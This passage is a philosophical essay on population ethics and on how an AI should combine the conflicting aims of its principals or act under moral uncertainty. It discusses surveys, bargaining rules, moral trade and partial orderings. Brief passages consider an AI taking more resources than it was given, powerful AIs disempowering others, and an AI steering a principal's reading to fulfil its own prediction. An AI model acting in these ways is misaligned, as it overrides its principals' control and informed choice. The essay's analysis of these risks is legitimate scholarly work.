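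Knutsson counts the fact that new beings can't consent to their creation as one consideration against creating them. But if consent were strictly required, nobody would be allowed to have children, while leaving a galaxy empty would never require the consent of the people who might have lived there. A consent rule would therefore always favour Joanne, so it couldn't serve as a neutral limit on the competing aims.

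Imagining what the settlers would agree to doesn't decide the matter either, because Gloor's two possible settlers give opposite answers to the same gamble.

Gloor gives the objection weight in his minimal morality but doesn't require consent. If Vera could prevent the 100 bad lives without giving up much, she would have to do it. If she couldn't, the settlers' good prospects seem to be enough for Gloor to let her go ahead. So the reply restricts how Vera may carry out Settle more than whether she may choose it. A critic who thinks a 1% risk of a terrible life is too much to impose on a stranger will find this far too permissive, and Gloor can't answer the critic by pointing to a fact about how much risk is acceptable.

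She doesn't need such a fact to object, though. With quasi-realism, Simon Blackburn tries to show that people who take moral judgments to express attitudes can still speak of moral truth, error and disagreement. On this approach, two people disagree if they hold attitudes that can't both be satisfied. A couple who want to spend the same evening at different restaurants disagree, even if neither restaurant is objectively better. Vera and Joanne disagree in the same way if Vera wants the settlers to exist and Joanne wants them never to exist.

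Gloor's "Exactly!" is therefore too quick. His reader could stop discussing whose intuitions were correct, but if they shared a budget, they would still have to discuss how to spend it. Each could point out consequences the other had missed, describe lives the other had failed to imagine, or offer a compromise. Joanne can also sincerely say that Vera ought not to fund Settle while agreeing that Vera has made no mistake about the facts.

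Saying that each person should follow her own population ethics would not be neutral either. Joanne can follow hers by having no children, but that does nothing for the 100 settlers at −40. If Vera controls the money, leaving the choice to each person means the settlers will exist.

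## An AI whose principals have chosen different views

Suppose the people who share the budget ask an AI to decide how to spend it. They are the AI's principals, meaning the people or bodies whose instructions or values it is meant to serve. Because they want incompatible things, the AI needs some rule for combining their aims into one plan. How often it will face such conflicts depends on how much people disagree, which psychologists and economists have only recently begun to measure.

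### What people say about adding people

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments run in the United States. In the first, about half of the 474 participants imagined a world with 1,000 inhabitants, some of whom always felt as if they were falling in love, while the rest always felt as if someone were torturing them. On average, these participants said about 76% of the inhabitants would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. The other participants gave almost the same answer when asked how much of a single life would have to be happy.

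Torture may just be more intense than falling in love, so a later experiment with 278 people used mild feelings and specified that the good and bad ones were equally intense. The average for populations fell to about 62%, and the most common answer was 51%. The earlier average amounts to giving misery about 3 times the weight of happiness, and the later one about 1.6 times. In the budget example, Relieve overtakes Settle only when misery has 39.6 times the weight of happiness, so the average participant is much closer to the total view than to the suffering-focused one.

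*Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, describes another survey by Caviola and others, which asked when people would push a button to create a new world. The answers to this question were much more cautious. On average, people wanted about 100 happy people for every unhappy one, compared with 99 in Settle. A few very demanding answers could have raised that average, and the center campaigns for giving priority to suffering. Still, people may be happy that a world like the settlers' exists and yet refuse to create it.

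Two of the nine experiments tested neutrality about creating happy people. In one, 157 people imagined a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral, and rated how adding one more person would change the world's value. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no change, adding a blissful person scored 5.06 and adding an utterly miserable one 3.08. So participants thought, on average, that the happy person improved the world about as much as the miserable one worsened it, which fits neither Narveson's slogan nor the procreation asymmetry. Caviola and colleagues also describe a survey by Dean Spears about a couple considering another child, in which only 15% accepted a strict asymmetry.

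In these cases, though, adding a new person makes no existing person worse off. Someone who thinks a new happy life makes the world better may still put existing people first when adding that life would make them worse off.

Many participants also gave inconsistent answers. In the last experiment, 482 people compared two possible populations. Half of them chose between 1,000 people at −100 and a population with the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at −90, −50 or −10. They tended to prefer the second, which contains more misery but has a better average. When asked in general terms whether it is good for new unhappy people to come into existence under such conditions, they tended to say it is bad, and 35% of them contradicted their own choices in this way. An AI that inferred these people's views from a single answer could easily get them wrong.

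An AI with several principals needs to know how individuals differ, which averages don't show. In *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, Allanson and Robson (2024) asked 115 British adults to divide budgets between two groups over 22 rounds. The money determined how healthy the people in each group would be, on a scale from 0 to 100, throughout their 80-year lives. In the last twelve rounds, the second group existed only if the participant chose to create it. Six participants never created it, 19 always did, and the rest created it in some rounds but not others.

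The researchers then estimated which ranking best explained each person's choices, for the 79 people whose choices fitted the model better than chance. About 63% seemed to care about total welfare, 22% about average welfare and 15% about a mixture. Just over half had a positive critical level, averaging 19 points. (The study has since appeared in a journal as *Experimental estimation of preferences on population health ethics*.)

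The 63% are not all totalists in this report's sense. Nearly all participants gave up a great deal of total health to help the worse-off group. The researchers used their estimates to predict how the 79 would vote on hypothetical policies. One policy produced three people with health levels of 40, 60 and 50. Another added a fourth person at 10, which raised total health, but the researchers predicted that nobody would vote for it.

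The experiment also detects suffering-focused views poorly. Zero on its scale is the worst health a participant can imagine, and many people would call such a life worse than no life. A critical level of 19 may simply be the point where a participant thinks life becomes worth living.

### A dispute about AI companies

People already argue about which population ethics should influence AI development. *Suicidal Compassion*, a guest commentary published in AI Frontiers in September 2026, claims that a large fraction of the people developing AI lean towards total utilitarianism. If AIs can be sentient and can turn resources into wellbeing more efficiently than people can, that view may favour replacing humanity with them. The essay warns that some of these developers might accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of vast numbers of happy AIs, though it doesn't claim that they want humanity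 replaced. It calls their influence an "insider threat".

The essay offers thin evidence about what employees believe. It lists personal ties between AI companies and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and that the essay calls utilitarian-aligned. It also cites the researcher Andrew Critch's guess that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior.

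The essay also says that the vast majority of the public rejects the utilitarian worldview. The surveys only partly support this. Most participants seem to think that a new happy life makes the world better. But they preferred a thousand people at +100 to a billion at +50, and a civilisation of one billion happy people to one of ten billion, even after the researchers ruled out overcrowding and shortages. People with these preferences would probably not want to fill the galaxy with happy minds, although none of the experiments asked about AIs.

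AI Frontiers recommends bringing AI closer to commonsense morality and offers one version, a theory called Eigenism, which says people should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected to them. This aim would appeal to many people who put existing people first, but an AI that followed it on everyone's behalf would side with them against the totalist. The essay's objection to a small group gambling with everybody's future is more persuasive, and it applies to any aim, including Eigenism.

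### Adding up three people's aims

Suppose the AI has three principals with equal claims. Marianne has adopted the total view and wants Settle. Joanne follows the simple suffering-focused formula and wants Relieve. Owen puts existing people first but counts possible misery, and he wants Enrich.

The AI could add up their gains from the table at the start of this report. Settle then scores 186,000, compared with 57,000 for Enrich and 3,000 for Relieve. Marianne gets her way because her formula produces the largest numbers, even though the other two would rather the AI did nothing than fund Settle.

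This sum treats a point in Marianne's column as equal to a point in Joanne's. Both columns use the same welfare scale, but the AI is now using them to measure how much each principal wants a project. Joanne may want to remove one point of misery more than Marianne wants to add fifty points of happiness. Settle still wins if we multiply all of Joanne's numbers by 10, but Enrich wins if we multiply them by 40, and Relieve wins if we multiply them by 60. None of these changes misrepresents Joanne, because they all preserve her ranking of the projects and the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

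A realist could say that the numbers measure how good each project is. Without a moral fact, only the principals' own preferences can set the scale, and each column by itself doesn't show how to compare it with the others.

One common remedy is to rescale each principal's numbers so that her worst option scores 0 and her best scores 1.

| Project | Marianne | Owen | Joanne | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
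| Enrich | 0.14 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.94 |
| Relieve | 0 | 0.15 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Settle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Enrich now wins easily. It is Owen's favourite, and Joanne doesn't mind it much, since it creates no misery.

The result of this method depends on which options are on the list, even though giving everyone a scale of the same length looks fair. Suppose someone proposes a fourth project, which would create 1,000 people at −40 and do nothing else. All three principals rank it last, at −40,000. Compared with this project, Settle looks nearly harmless to Joanne, so its score rises from 0 to 0.88 on her scale, and it rises from 0 to 0.53 on Owen's. The sums are now 2.40 for Settle, 2.27 for Enrich and 1.77 for Relieve, so a supporter of Settle could win by proposing a project that nobody wants.

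Voting avoids this problem if the principals compare two projects at a time. As in the vote between Vera's possible selves, Enrich beats each of the other two projects by two votes to one, and adding a terrible fourth project changes neither result. But votes don't measure how much each principal cares, so if more than half were totalists, Settle would win however strongly the others objected.

The AI could also exclude any project that leaves someone worse off than doing nothing, then multiply the principals' gains over doing nothing, as in the economist John Nash's theory of bargaining. Rescaling one person's numbers multiplies every project's score by the same amount, so the AI doesn't need a common scale. The rule excludes Settle, because Owen and Joanne would both lose. Enrich scores zero, because Joanne gains nothing from it. Relieve gives each of them 1,000 points, for a product of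 one billion, the highest score.

Joanne benefits here because her aim is hard to satisfy. If Enrich also removed two points of misery, its product would be about 1.6 billion and it would win. The rule also needs a baseline, and the principals may not agree that doing nothing is the right one.

### Dividing the money

The AI could also give each principal a third of the budget to spend on her favourite project. If returns are constant, a third of the money buys a third of the results, so Settle would create 3,300 happy people and about 33 miserable ones.

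Each principal's total includes the effects of all three projects. Marianne gains 74,500 points, most of them from her own share, and Owen gains 8,500. Joanne's share removes about 333 points of misery but Marianne's adds about 1,333, so Joanne loses 1,000 points and would be better off if the AI had spent none of the budget.

Equal shares are therefore less fair than they sound. Joanne cares about what happens everywhere, but her third of the money gives her no control over how the others use theirs. Dividing a cake is different because nobody suffers from what the others do with their slices.

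Suppose careful planning would let a full budget create 9,000 people at +20 and none below zero. On Marianne's view this safe settlement is worse than ordinary Settle, since it is worth 180,000 points instead of 194,000, but Joanne could offer her three percentage points of the budget to choose it. The AI would then spend 36.3% of the money on the safe settlement, 33.3% on Enrich and 30.3% on Relieve.

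| Plan | Marianne | Owen | Joanne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no deal | 74,500 | 8,500 | −1,000 |
| Safe settlement, three points from Joanne | 75,200 | 9,800 | 300 |

All three do better with the deal than without it. The AI can see this without comparing Marianne's points with Joanne's, because each prefers the second plan by her own standards. Philosophers call this kind of exchange a moral trade. It works because Marianne cares much less about 100 miserable settlers than Joanne does, and sparing them requires only a modest sacrifice from her.

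### What the deal depends on

Marianne has a reason to cheat. If she took the three extra points and then funded ordinary Settle, she would gain about 80,300 points, and Joanne would lose about 1,150, which is more than she would lose without a deal. An AI that spends the money itself can prevent this, as long as all three trust it and it can check how the settlers' lives turn out. It might be impossible to guarantee that none of the thousands of settlers will have a miserable life, so in practice Joanne would probably get only a lower risk of this.

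How much Joanne should give Marianne is also open to dispute. Marianne needs at least 2.6 percentage points to make up for choosing the safe settlement. Joanne would be better off giving up her entire third than having no deal, because she would end up at zero rather than −1,000. If Marianne drove the hardest possible bargain, she would gain 129,500 points. No fact makes either amount correct, but the AI still has to choose an amount or let the principals bargain over it.

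Marianne could do even better by threatening to fund a careless version of Settle, with 300 miserable people and 9,700 happy ones, unless Joanne pays. Funding this with her third of the budget would leave her 4,000 points worse off than funding ordinary Settle, so her only reason to do it would be to frighten Joanne. If such threats worked, people would have a reason to find out what others most want to prevent and prepare to do it. The AI could discourage such threats by comparing every deal with what each principal would have done if bargaining had been impossible.

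Even that baseline may favour Marianne too much. Under Gloor's minimal morality, someone who can prevent miserable lives without giving up much has to do so. Marianne values the safe settlement about 7% less than ordinary Settle. If that isn't much to give up, she owes the settlers the safe version anyway, and Joanne shouldn't have to compensate her for it. With equal shares and no compensation, Marianne would gain about 69,800 points, Owen 9,800 and Joanne 300. An AI therefore has to decide what its principals owe other people before it can decide which concessions they should be compensated for.

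It also has to justify the equal shares. Perhaps Owen speaks for 800 people and Marianne and Joanne for 100 each, or perhaps Marianne earned most of the money. If the AI based the shares on opinion surveys, they would depend on which survey it used, because people who would call the settlers' world good but wouldn't push the button could be counted on either side.

### When the budget is very large

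With constant returns, money spent for one principal is money that the others could have used. This changes if some aims are easier to satisfy than others. Suppose the budget is a thousand times larger, but there are still 950 people to enrich and 50 to relieve, and nobody would benefit from more than the original projects offered. The AI can then complete Enrich and Relieve with 0.1% of the money each. If it spends the remaining 99.8% on the safe settlement, Owen and Joanne both get everything they could want from the budget, and Marianne gets about 93% of what she would get if the whole budget went to ordinary Settle.

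According to AI Frontiers, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe such a compromise in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. It gives 99.99% of resources to "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get far more wellbeing from resources than humans do, and 0.01% to humans. AI Frontiers objects that this would leave humans in a terrarium, and that in practice nobody can control the outcome so precisely. If the interests of humans and AIs conflicted, it expects utilitarians to choose the AIs.

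The example partly supports the objection. A tiny share satisfies Owen and Joanne only because the settlement is safe. If the AI spent 99.8% of the larger budget on ordinary Settle, it would create almost 100,000 people at −40, and Joanne would lose about four million points whatever happened to her own small project. Owen also needs some assurance that the settlers, or the digital minds, won't later take the resources his people live on. So the size of each person's share matters less than what the others may do with theirs and whether anyone can stop them.

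### Asking the principals which rule to use

Since different rules favour different principals, we could also aggregate people's preferences about how to aggregate. Someone suggested this on an online forum, and Gloor liked the idea. He thought it might seem inelegant to people who expect population ethics to have an objectively correct solution, but he found that expectation confused. He thought we would probably want some kind of democratic compromise for collective decisions.

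Gloor also thought that a benevolent AI should follow preference utilitarianism, while individuals could choose to do much less for others. But preference utilitarianism leaves open which beings to create, and it doesn't provide a scale for comparing Marianne's preferences with Joanne's.

Suppose the AI asks its three principals to choose between adding raw gains, voting in pairs and multiplying gains. If they know which project each rule selects, they will see the choice of a rule as a choice of a project. Marianne will want to add, since that leads to Settle. Owen will want to vote, and Joanne will want to multiply. The AI now needs a rule to combine these preferences, and each of the three rules selects itself. If the AI adds up their gains, for example, adding wins. Asking the principals about rules therefore doesn't settle which project to choose.

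The principals could find it easier to agree on a rule if they had to choose it before they knew what it would be used for. Joanne might accept voting if she expected to be in the majority about half the time, and Marianne might give up on adding everyone's scores if she worried that someone whose formula produced even larger numbers would join. People may also care about a procedure for its own sake. Someone could think everyone deserves an equal vote, even though she would often lose.

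Finding out what the public thinks about such rules takes some care. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) used a survey to compare a utilitarian approach to compromise with a contractualist one. Before admitting anyone, the researchers gave them 13 questions, mostly about reading simple charts, and explained how to answer them. Only 646 of the 3,239 people who tried got them all right. People who struggle with the charts may still have views about fairness, but an AI couldn't learn those views just by sending everyone a form and counting the answers.

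### When the settlers can vote

So far the list of principals has been fixed, but Settle creates new people. It would be odd to say that an AI must serve the existing thousand but may ignore the settlers once they are alive. If the settlers become principals too, the decision about whether to create them changes who will make later decisions.

Suppose the thousand existing people are divided equally between the three aims, and the AI divides each year's budget in proportion to how many people hold each aim. In the first year, a third of the money goes to Settle and creates about 3,333 people. If all new settlers adopt Marianne's aim, her side grows from 33% of the population to 85%. The next year's budget then creates almost 8,500 more settlers, and her side reaches 95%. Owen and Joanne have lost no supporters, but together their sides now control only about 5% of the budget. Since their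 aims don't involve creating people, they can't catch up without abandoning those aims.

The settlers may not vote as Marianne hopes. The miserable ones could well side with Joanne. The happy ones are existing people now, so they may prefer a version of Enrich that benefits them rather than share their new home with another ten thousand settlers.

Digital minds could make this much less of an obstacle. If a company can copy an AI at little cost and choose what the AI wants, it can create as many supporters as it can afford to run. These supporters might be sincere. Anyone who objects that the company chose their values would need to explain why that matters more for AIs than for children, whose parents also try to pass on their values.

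The AI could keep the original thousand as its only principals. That would remove the incentive to create voters, but the ten thousand settlers would then have no say in decisions about their own lives. Minimal morality would still protect them from mistreatment, as it protects animals, though most people would want more than that for human beings.

Alternatively, Marianne's settlers could share her side's original third of the vote. She would then gain no influence over the others, however many people she created. But after the first year about 3,667 people would be sharing that third, while Owen's 333 supporters would still have a third. Each settler would have one-eleventh of the influence of one of Owen's supporters, merely because Marianne's project created them.

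The AI could also give the settlers full votes on how they live but leave decisions about creating more people to a body whose membership doesn't grow when someone creates supporters. The two would sometimes overlap, since new arrivals need land and money. And if only the original thousand belong to that body, someone will have to replace them when they die.

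## An AI whose principals have not chosen

Marianne, Owen and Joanne know what they want, but most people have never had to decide whether a new happy life makes the future better. Suppose Vera controls the budget alone, hasn't started her reading yet, and asks an AI to spend the money well. When the AI asks which population ethics she has in mind, she says she has never thought about it.

The AI can't stay neutral by leaving the money in the bank, because then the settlers will never live and 50 people will stay at −20. Greaves and Ord (2017) point out in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* that inaction is also an action in the relevant sense, so nobody can avoid acting by waiting for philosophers to settle the question.

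The problem also comes up in more ordinary settings. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley 2019) mentions software that helps a hospital allocate doctors' time, laboratory tests and money. Such software has to trade off different people's length of life, quality of life and fertility. If the hospital tells it to maximise healthy years of life, somebody has to decide whether to count the years lived by children who exist only because of fertility treatment. Counting them moves the software towards the total view and excluding them moves it towards a person-affecting view, but the programmer may not notice having made a choice.

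### Weighing the views by probability

Philosophers who aren't sure which ranking is correct have a similar problem. They could follow the theory they find most likely, but someone who considers many theories may be only 10% confident in her favourite. Greaves and Ord object that she might then choose an option she is 90% sure is much worse. They concentrate on another rule, which multiplies the value each view gives an option by the probability that the view is correct, and adds up the results:

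$$E(X) = \sum_{v} p_v \, V_v(X)$$

If the AI gives each of the three views a probability of one third, Settle is worth 62,000 points, Enrich 19,000 and Relieve 1,000. Settle ranks first overall, although it ranks last on two of the three views.

As with the three principals, the result depends on how we compare one view's points with another's. The total and person-affecting views both value making an existing person better off, so one solution is to treat a point for an existing person as worth the same on each. Greaves and Ord show that, on this scale, the total view tends to determine the choice once enough possible people are at stake. On the total view, the value of creating people grows in proportion to their number. On most of the rival views they consider, the case against creating them comes from a loss to existing people or a fall in average wellbeing, and neither grows without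 limit. So however improbable the total view is, it outweighs these rivals when the population is large enough. Greaves and Ord call this "overpowering".

They estimate the point at which this could happen if humanity settled one in a million of the galaxy's planets, or about 100,000. Each settlement would last 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and lives half as good as those on Earth. To make this possible, people on Earth would give up 10% of their quality of life for a hundred years. The net gain on the total view is 100 million times the loss on a person-affecting view. An AI using this rule would therefore go ahead if it gave the total view a probability of just over one in 100 million.

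That person-affecting view gives no weight to possible people, while the one in this report counts their misery, which makes a large difference. Suppose the AI considers only the total view and a person-affecting view, and we enlarge Settle without changing Enrich. The table shows how probable the total view has to be before Settle beats Enrich.

| Number of settlers | If possible people never count | If possible misery counts |
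|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14.7% | 16.4% |
| 100,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| 1 million | 0.15% | 2.2% |
| 10 million | 0.015% | 2.0% |

The first threshold falls towards zero, but the second never falls below about 2% because the number of miserable settlers grows along with the number of happy ones.

Greaves and Ord acknowledge that a view could avoid being overpowered if its objection grew without limit, but they doubt that many serious candidates have this feature. Their list includes no suffering-focused view. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, observes that views that treat happiness and suffering asymmetrically are unbounded, as the total view is. If the AI weighed the total view against a view that counts only misery, at 100 points for each point on our scale, it would need to be more than 67% confident in the total view to fund even an enormous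 version of Settle.

Critical-level theories are the one partial exception they discuss. Someone who divides her confidence among several critical levels acts on their weighted average. If the AI split its confidence equally between the total view (a critical level of 0) and a critical level of 40, it would act as if the level were 20. Settle would then be worth −6,000 points, and a bigger settlement would be worse.

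So large numbers favour whichever unbounded views the AI started with, on whatever scale it gave them. We might take this as a reason to reject the rule. Greaves and Ord contrast "Pascal's mugging" with fire insurance. In the mugging, a man asks for your wallet and promises any reward you name, arguing that you can't be certain he is lying. It seems wrong to hand it over however large the reward, but it's sensible to insure a house that will almost certainly never burn down. They think the total view is more like the fire, because an honest inquirer should give it a probability of at least about 1%. They also say it isn't unreasonable to reject the rule because of what it implies.

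### What is the AI unsure about?

The comparison with insurance assumes that a view about populations can be right or wrong. A house will either burn down or not, and the owner doesn't know which. If no ranking of populations is correct, it isn't clear what a one-third probability for the total view would mean.

In *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension*, Gloor (2022) wrote that he knew of little discussion of how anti-realists should understand moral uncertainty. He proposed replacing the idea with three narrower ones. A person can be unsure what she would value after reflection, her values can be under-defined, or she can be unsure whether moral realism is true.

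In the first, the AI can try to predict which view Vera will adopt. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that she will adopt the total view, a 50% chance that she will put existing people first, and a 30% chance that she will adopt the simple suffering-focused view. With these probabilities, the formula above gives Settle 35,600 points, Enrich 19,950 and Relieve 1,000. The AI would therefore fund Settle, even though it believes there is an 80% chance that Vera will rank it last.

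This needn't be absurd, since we often give weight to unlikely preferences. A cook who thinks a guest has a 5% chance of being allergic to nuts will leave them out, even if the guest would probably enjoy them. But the cook can compare a missed pleasure with a trip to hospital, because both happen to the same guest. The AI would have to know whether Vera the totalist would mind losing Settle much more than the other possible Veras would mind getting it, and the points don't measure that.

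Predicting what a principal will choose also doesn't give an AI permission to act on that choice. A surgeon who is sure that a patient will agree to an operation still has to ask, if the patient is awake. The AI can also influence what it is predicting. If it predicts that Vera will become a totalist, and her conclusion depends on what she reads first, recommending Carlsmith's essay about Wilbur's machine makes the prediction more likely to come true.

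If Vera's values are under-defined, she has no settled conclusion for the AI to predict, and the 20% figure would depend on which reading order the AI happened to imagine for her.

The AI may also be uncertain about realism itself. Greaves and Ord note that a theory on which all options are equally good drops out of the calculation, even at a probability of 99.9%. This doesn't mean the AI should act as if realism were true, however unlikely realism is, because anti-realism doesn't imply that all options are equally good. If anti-realism is true, Vera will still care how the money was spent, and the 50 people at −20 will still want help. To justify acting on realism alone, the AI would have to show that a small chance of objective value matters more than what these people want, and it can't show that with the formula by itself.

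### Leaving some comparisons open

Eckersley argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should use objectives that leave some outcomes unranked. There is no political consensus on which of the attractive conditions in the impossibility theorems to give up, so he thinks it would be irresponsible to build in a choice.

Eckersley considers two alternatives. The first is a partial ordering, in which the AI can judge one outcome better than another, judge them equal, or leave them unranked. The second gives each comparison a probability, such as a 70% chance that one outcome is better than the other. He suggests justifying the second by supposing that a correct ranking exists and we don't know what it is. An anti-realist will find the partial ordering more natural, because it doesn't assume a correct ranking and can represent someone torn between aims she can't trade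 off against each other.

Arrhenius's sixth theorem compares five populations in a ring, from J to N and back to J. An AI that wants to leave some of these comparisons undecided has to leave at least two open. Suppose it accepts the first four and tries to leave only the last one, between N and J, undecided. It then ranks J at least as high as K, K at least as high as L, L above M, and M at least as high as N. Together these rankings put J above N, so the AI has rejected one of the theorem's conditions instead of leaving it undecided.

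The second theorem concerns probabilities. Every consistent ranking breaks the ring somewhere, so the probabilities of a break at each comparison add up to at least 100%. In a ring of $n$ comparisons, at least one comparison therefore has a probability of $1/n$ or more of being broken. This minimum is 20% for five comparisons and a third for the circle of A, A+ and B in the mere addition argument.

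These results apply to an AI that aims not to reject any of the conditions outright. They don't show that an AI ought to be undecided. A totalist, for example, rejects Weak Quality Addition and can rank all five populations with complete confidence.

For Vera's AI, the obvious partial ordering ranks one option above another only if all three views support this.

| Comparison | Total view | Person-affecting view | Suffering-focused view | Result |
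|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relieve or nothing | Relieve | Relieve | Relieve | Relieve |
| Enrich or nothing | Enrich | Enrich | equal | Enrich, or at worst a tie |
| Settle or nothing | Settle | nothing | nothing | open |
| Settle or Enrich | Settle | Enrich | Enrich | open |
| Settle or Relieve | Settle | Relieve | Relieve | open |
| Enrich or Relieve | Enrich | Enrich | Relieve | open |

The ordering rules out doing nothing but doesn't settle which of the three projects to fund. The AI might decide to act only where there is a definite improvement over doing nothing on every view, and it would then fund Relieve. That would forgo 28,500 points on two of the views to gain 1,000 on the third. As in bargaining, the rule favours the aim that is hardest to satisfy.

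The rule also depends on which views the AI consults. Greaves and Ord mention a "Reverse Total View", on which the value of a future is minus its sum of welfare. If the AI also consulted this view, even Relieve would no longer have unanimous support. Greaves and Ord call the view completely implausible. An anti-realist can't call it false, but she can exclude it on the grounds that Vera won't adopt it and nobody else affected wants the AI to follow it. It would be much harder to exclude the average view on those grounds.

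Eckersley lists several things an undecided AI could do, such as ask for supervision, choose at random, look harder for a clearly better option, or do research to break the tie, but he thinks none is ideal. He also suggests a rule for AIs that have probabilities: take the option most likely to be best if it leads the next by some margin, and otherwise ask a person. On the AI's forecast for Vera, Enrich leads Relieve by 20 percentage points, so the AI would fund Enrich if the required margin were 10 points and ask her if it were 30. The rule depends only on how likely each option is to be best, not on how much better it would be. Making Settle a thousand times larger therefore wouldn't change the outcome, but the AI would also ignore a small chance of a disaster.

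He also wants AIs to be undecided for another reason. He conjectures that powerful AIs with open-ended objectives they are certain of will almost always try to disempower everyone else, and that AIs with uncertain objectives won't do so unless others threaten a wide range of objectives. He compares this with totalitarian politics, which has often rested on moral certainty. He hasn't proved either conjecture, and the second is open to doubt. An AI that might end up funding Settle, Enrich or Relieve will need money whichever it funds, so it could try to take more than Vera gave it.

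### Choosing something permissible

Vera's AI may only need to find an acceptable project, rather than the best one. Gloor advises in *Population ethics without axiology* that where people's goals leave a question open, under minimal morality they should "pick a permissible option". An altruist will want more than that, but if she hasn't said what she means by "best", an AI that searches for the best option on her behalf has to decide what it means.

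Settle in its original form would probably fail this test. The 100 settlers at −40 can complain that the AI created them for a life of misery. If Vera were a totalist, she could answer with the defence Gloor allows creators, that she accepted the risk for the sake of the other 9,900. An AI acting for an undecided Vera can't say this, because nobody has adopted the aim that would justify the risk. It therefore has more reason to be careful with possible people than a committed totalist does.

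The AI can drop Settle or change it. The safe settlement from the moral trade creates nobody below zero, so it is at least as good as doing nothing on all three views. If careful planning can't guarantee that nobody will be miserable, the AI could start with a smaller settlement and see how the first lives turn out.

That leaves Enrich, Relieve and perhaps the safe settlement. Minimal morality includes some duty to help where helping is easy, so the AI has a reason to do something for the 50 people at −20. It's less clear that spending the whole budget on them counts as easy. The AI could pick any of the three, divide the money, or ask the existing thousand people what they would like. If it picks one, it should tell Vera that the others were also acceptable, so that she doesn't think it found the only right answer.

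### Waiting for an answer

The AI could also ask Vera to think about it. If it waits and she later chooses Settle, it can still create the settlers. But if it creates them first and she then decides against it, it can't undo their creation without killing people who want to live. This is a strong reason to ask before creating anyone.

The loss from a delay depends on the project. Suppose the 50 people have 40 years left on average, and Relieve would help them equally in each year. A year's delay then loses 25 of its 1,000 points on all three views. If Settle would create its people evenly over the next century, and would end on the same date whenever it began, a year's delay means 100 fewer settlers and a loss of 1,940 points on the total view. If the AI could start a year later and still create 10,000 people with equally good prospects, there would be no loss on the total view, although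 they would be different people. If the offer of land expires tonight, a delay loses all 194,000 points.

On the other two views, losing Settle isn't a loss. A policy of waiting whenever someone proposes to create people therefore always works against the totalist. If Vera never decides, the AI has in effect decided against the settlers for her. The AI could ask her to set a deadline and to say in advance what it should do if she misses it.

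While it waits for Vera to choose, the AI can spend a little of the budget where the views agree. A tenth would bring five of the 50 people up to zero. This leaves less for whatever she eventually chooses, but none of the views counts it as worse than never spending the money.

Keeping options open also gives an undecided AI a reason to prevent human extinction, as well as a reason to postpone irreversible settlement, because if humanity dies out, nobody can later choose the total view and act on it. This reasoning isn't neutral toward someone who thinks the best population is an empty one. The AI can give her a better reason, which is that the people alive now want to go on living.

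When the AI does ask, it should describe lives and choices instead of asking Vera whether she is a totalist. It should ask her both whether a world is good and whether she would create it, since people who would call a world good may still refuse to create it.

### How often do the views disagree?

The AI might rarely need Vera's answer. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020) argue in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* that we may already know enough to choose good climate policies without settling which ranking is correct. The total and average views can disagree about how much worse a weaker policy would be and still agree on the best one, as with the emissions cuts mentioned earlier.

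They give an example they think could be realistic. Suppose a government in a developing country invests in girls' education and women's social status. The women and those around them live better lives. Some of the women choose to have fewer children, which the total view counts as a loss if those children would have had good lives. But if the policy also reduces the threat from climate change, the expected number of good lives in later centuries may rise by more than current births fall. Total welfare, average welfare and perhaps the welfare of the worst off would then increase.

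Arrhenius and colleagues claim that every plausible ranking in the literature would recommend this policy, which is too strong if we include suffering-focused views. A longer and larger human future will contain some miserable lives, and on the simple suffering-focused view the extra happy lives do not compensate for them. Someone with that view might still support the policy because it helps people who are badly off today, but would need to know whether it reduces misery overall. Arrhenius and colleagues make an exception for other animals, whose numbers may respond to policy much more than their average welfare does.

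Settling new regions looks harder than climate policy. In the climate example, everyone wants better lives for the women, and the change in population size is a side effect that happens to support the same choice. In Settle, the larger population is the project's purpose. A totalist wants as many settlers as possible with lives like these, while on the other two views the best number is zero.

The views could agree if the settlement also helped people who already exist. Suppose the safe settlement sent back enough goods to raise the 50 from −20 to 0 and the other 950 by 31 points each. It would then be worth 210,450 points on the total view, 30,450 on the person-affecting view and 1,000 on the suffering-focused view. Each view would rank it at least as high as every other project, so the AI could fund it without asking Vera about population ethics. Eckersley's advice to search for a clearly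 preferable action is most useful here. But the AI would have to be confident that the settlement would send the goods, because without them the views would disagree again.

Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears offer a second reason to worry less. The impossibility theorems allow populations of any size, but no policy will ever create more than some enormous finite number of people. They suggest an upper limit as high as 10<sup>58</sup>, Bostrom's estimate of how many simulated human lives a superintelligence could create. Within such a limit, a ranking can satisfy bounded versions of all the attractive conditions while leaving open how to rank larger populations.

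This is little help to an undecided AI. The proposed ranking retains the principles behind the total view for populations within the limit, so anyone who uses it has already taken a side on Settle. It would also still allow something very like the repugnant conclusion. On the total view, a trillion minds at +1 outrank ten billion people at +80, and both populations are far below 10<sup>58</sup>.

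### What AIs do without instructions

An AI that nobody has told what to do about population ethics may still lean toward some view, and part of that leaning can come from its training. A developer might ask many people to compare pairs of outcomes and then train a network to predict their answers. Eckersley warns that pooling the preferences of people who already exist may commit the AI to a more person-affecting view, since possible people can't take part. If the network gives every outcome a single score, it also ranks every pair of populations, so it must violate at least one condition of each impossibility theorem, without anyone having chosen which.

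Tests of current language models provide little evidence about this leaning. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) measured how far models endorse two parts of utilitarian thinking: impartial beneficence, which is concern for everyone's welfare regardless of their ties to us, and instrumental harm, which is harming some people for a greater overall good. Most models strongly endorsed impartial beneficence and strongly rejected instrumental harm. This combination matched neither the views of the ordinary people in the comparison sample nor any particular moral theory. Smaller models tended to endorse impartial beneficence extremely strongly, while larger ones were closer to the human sample.

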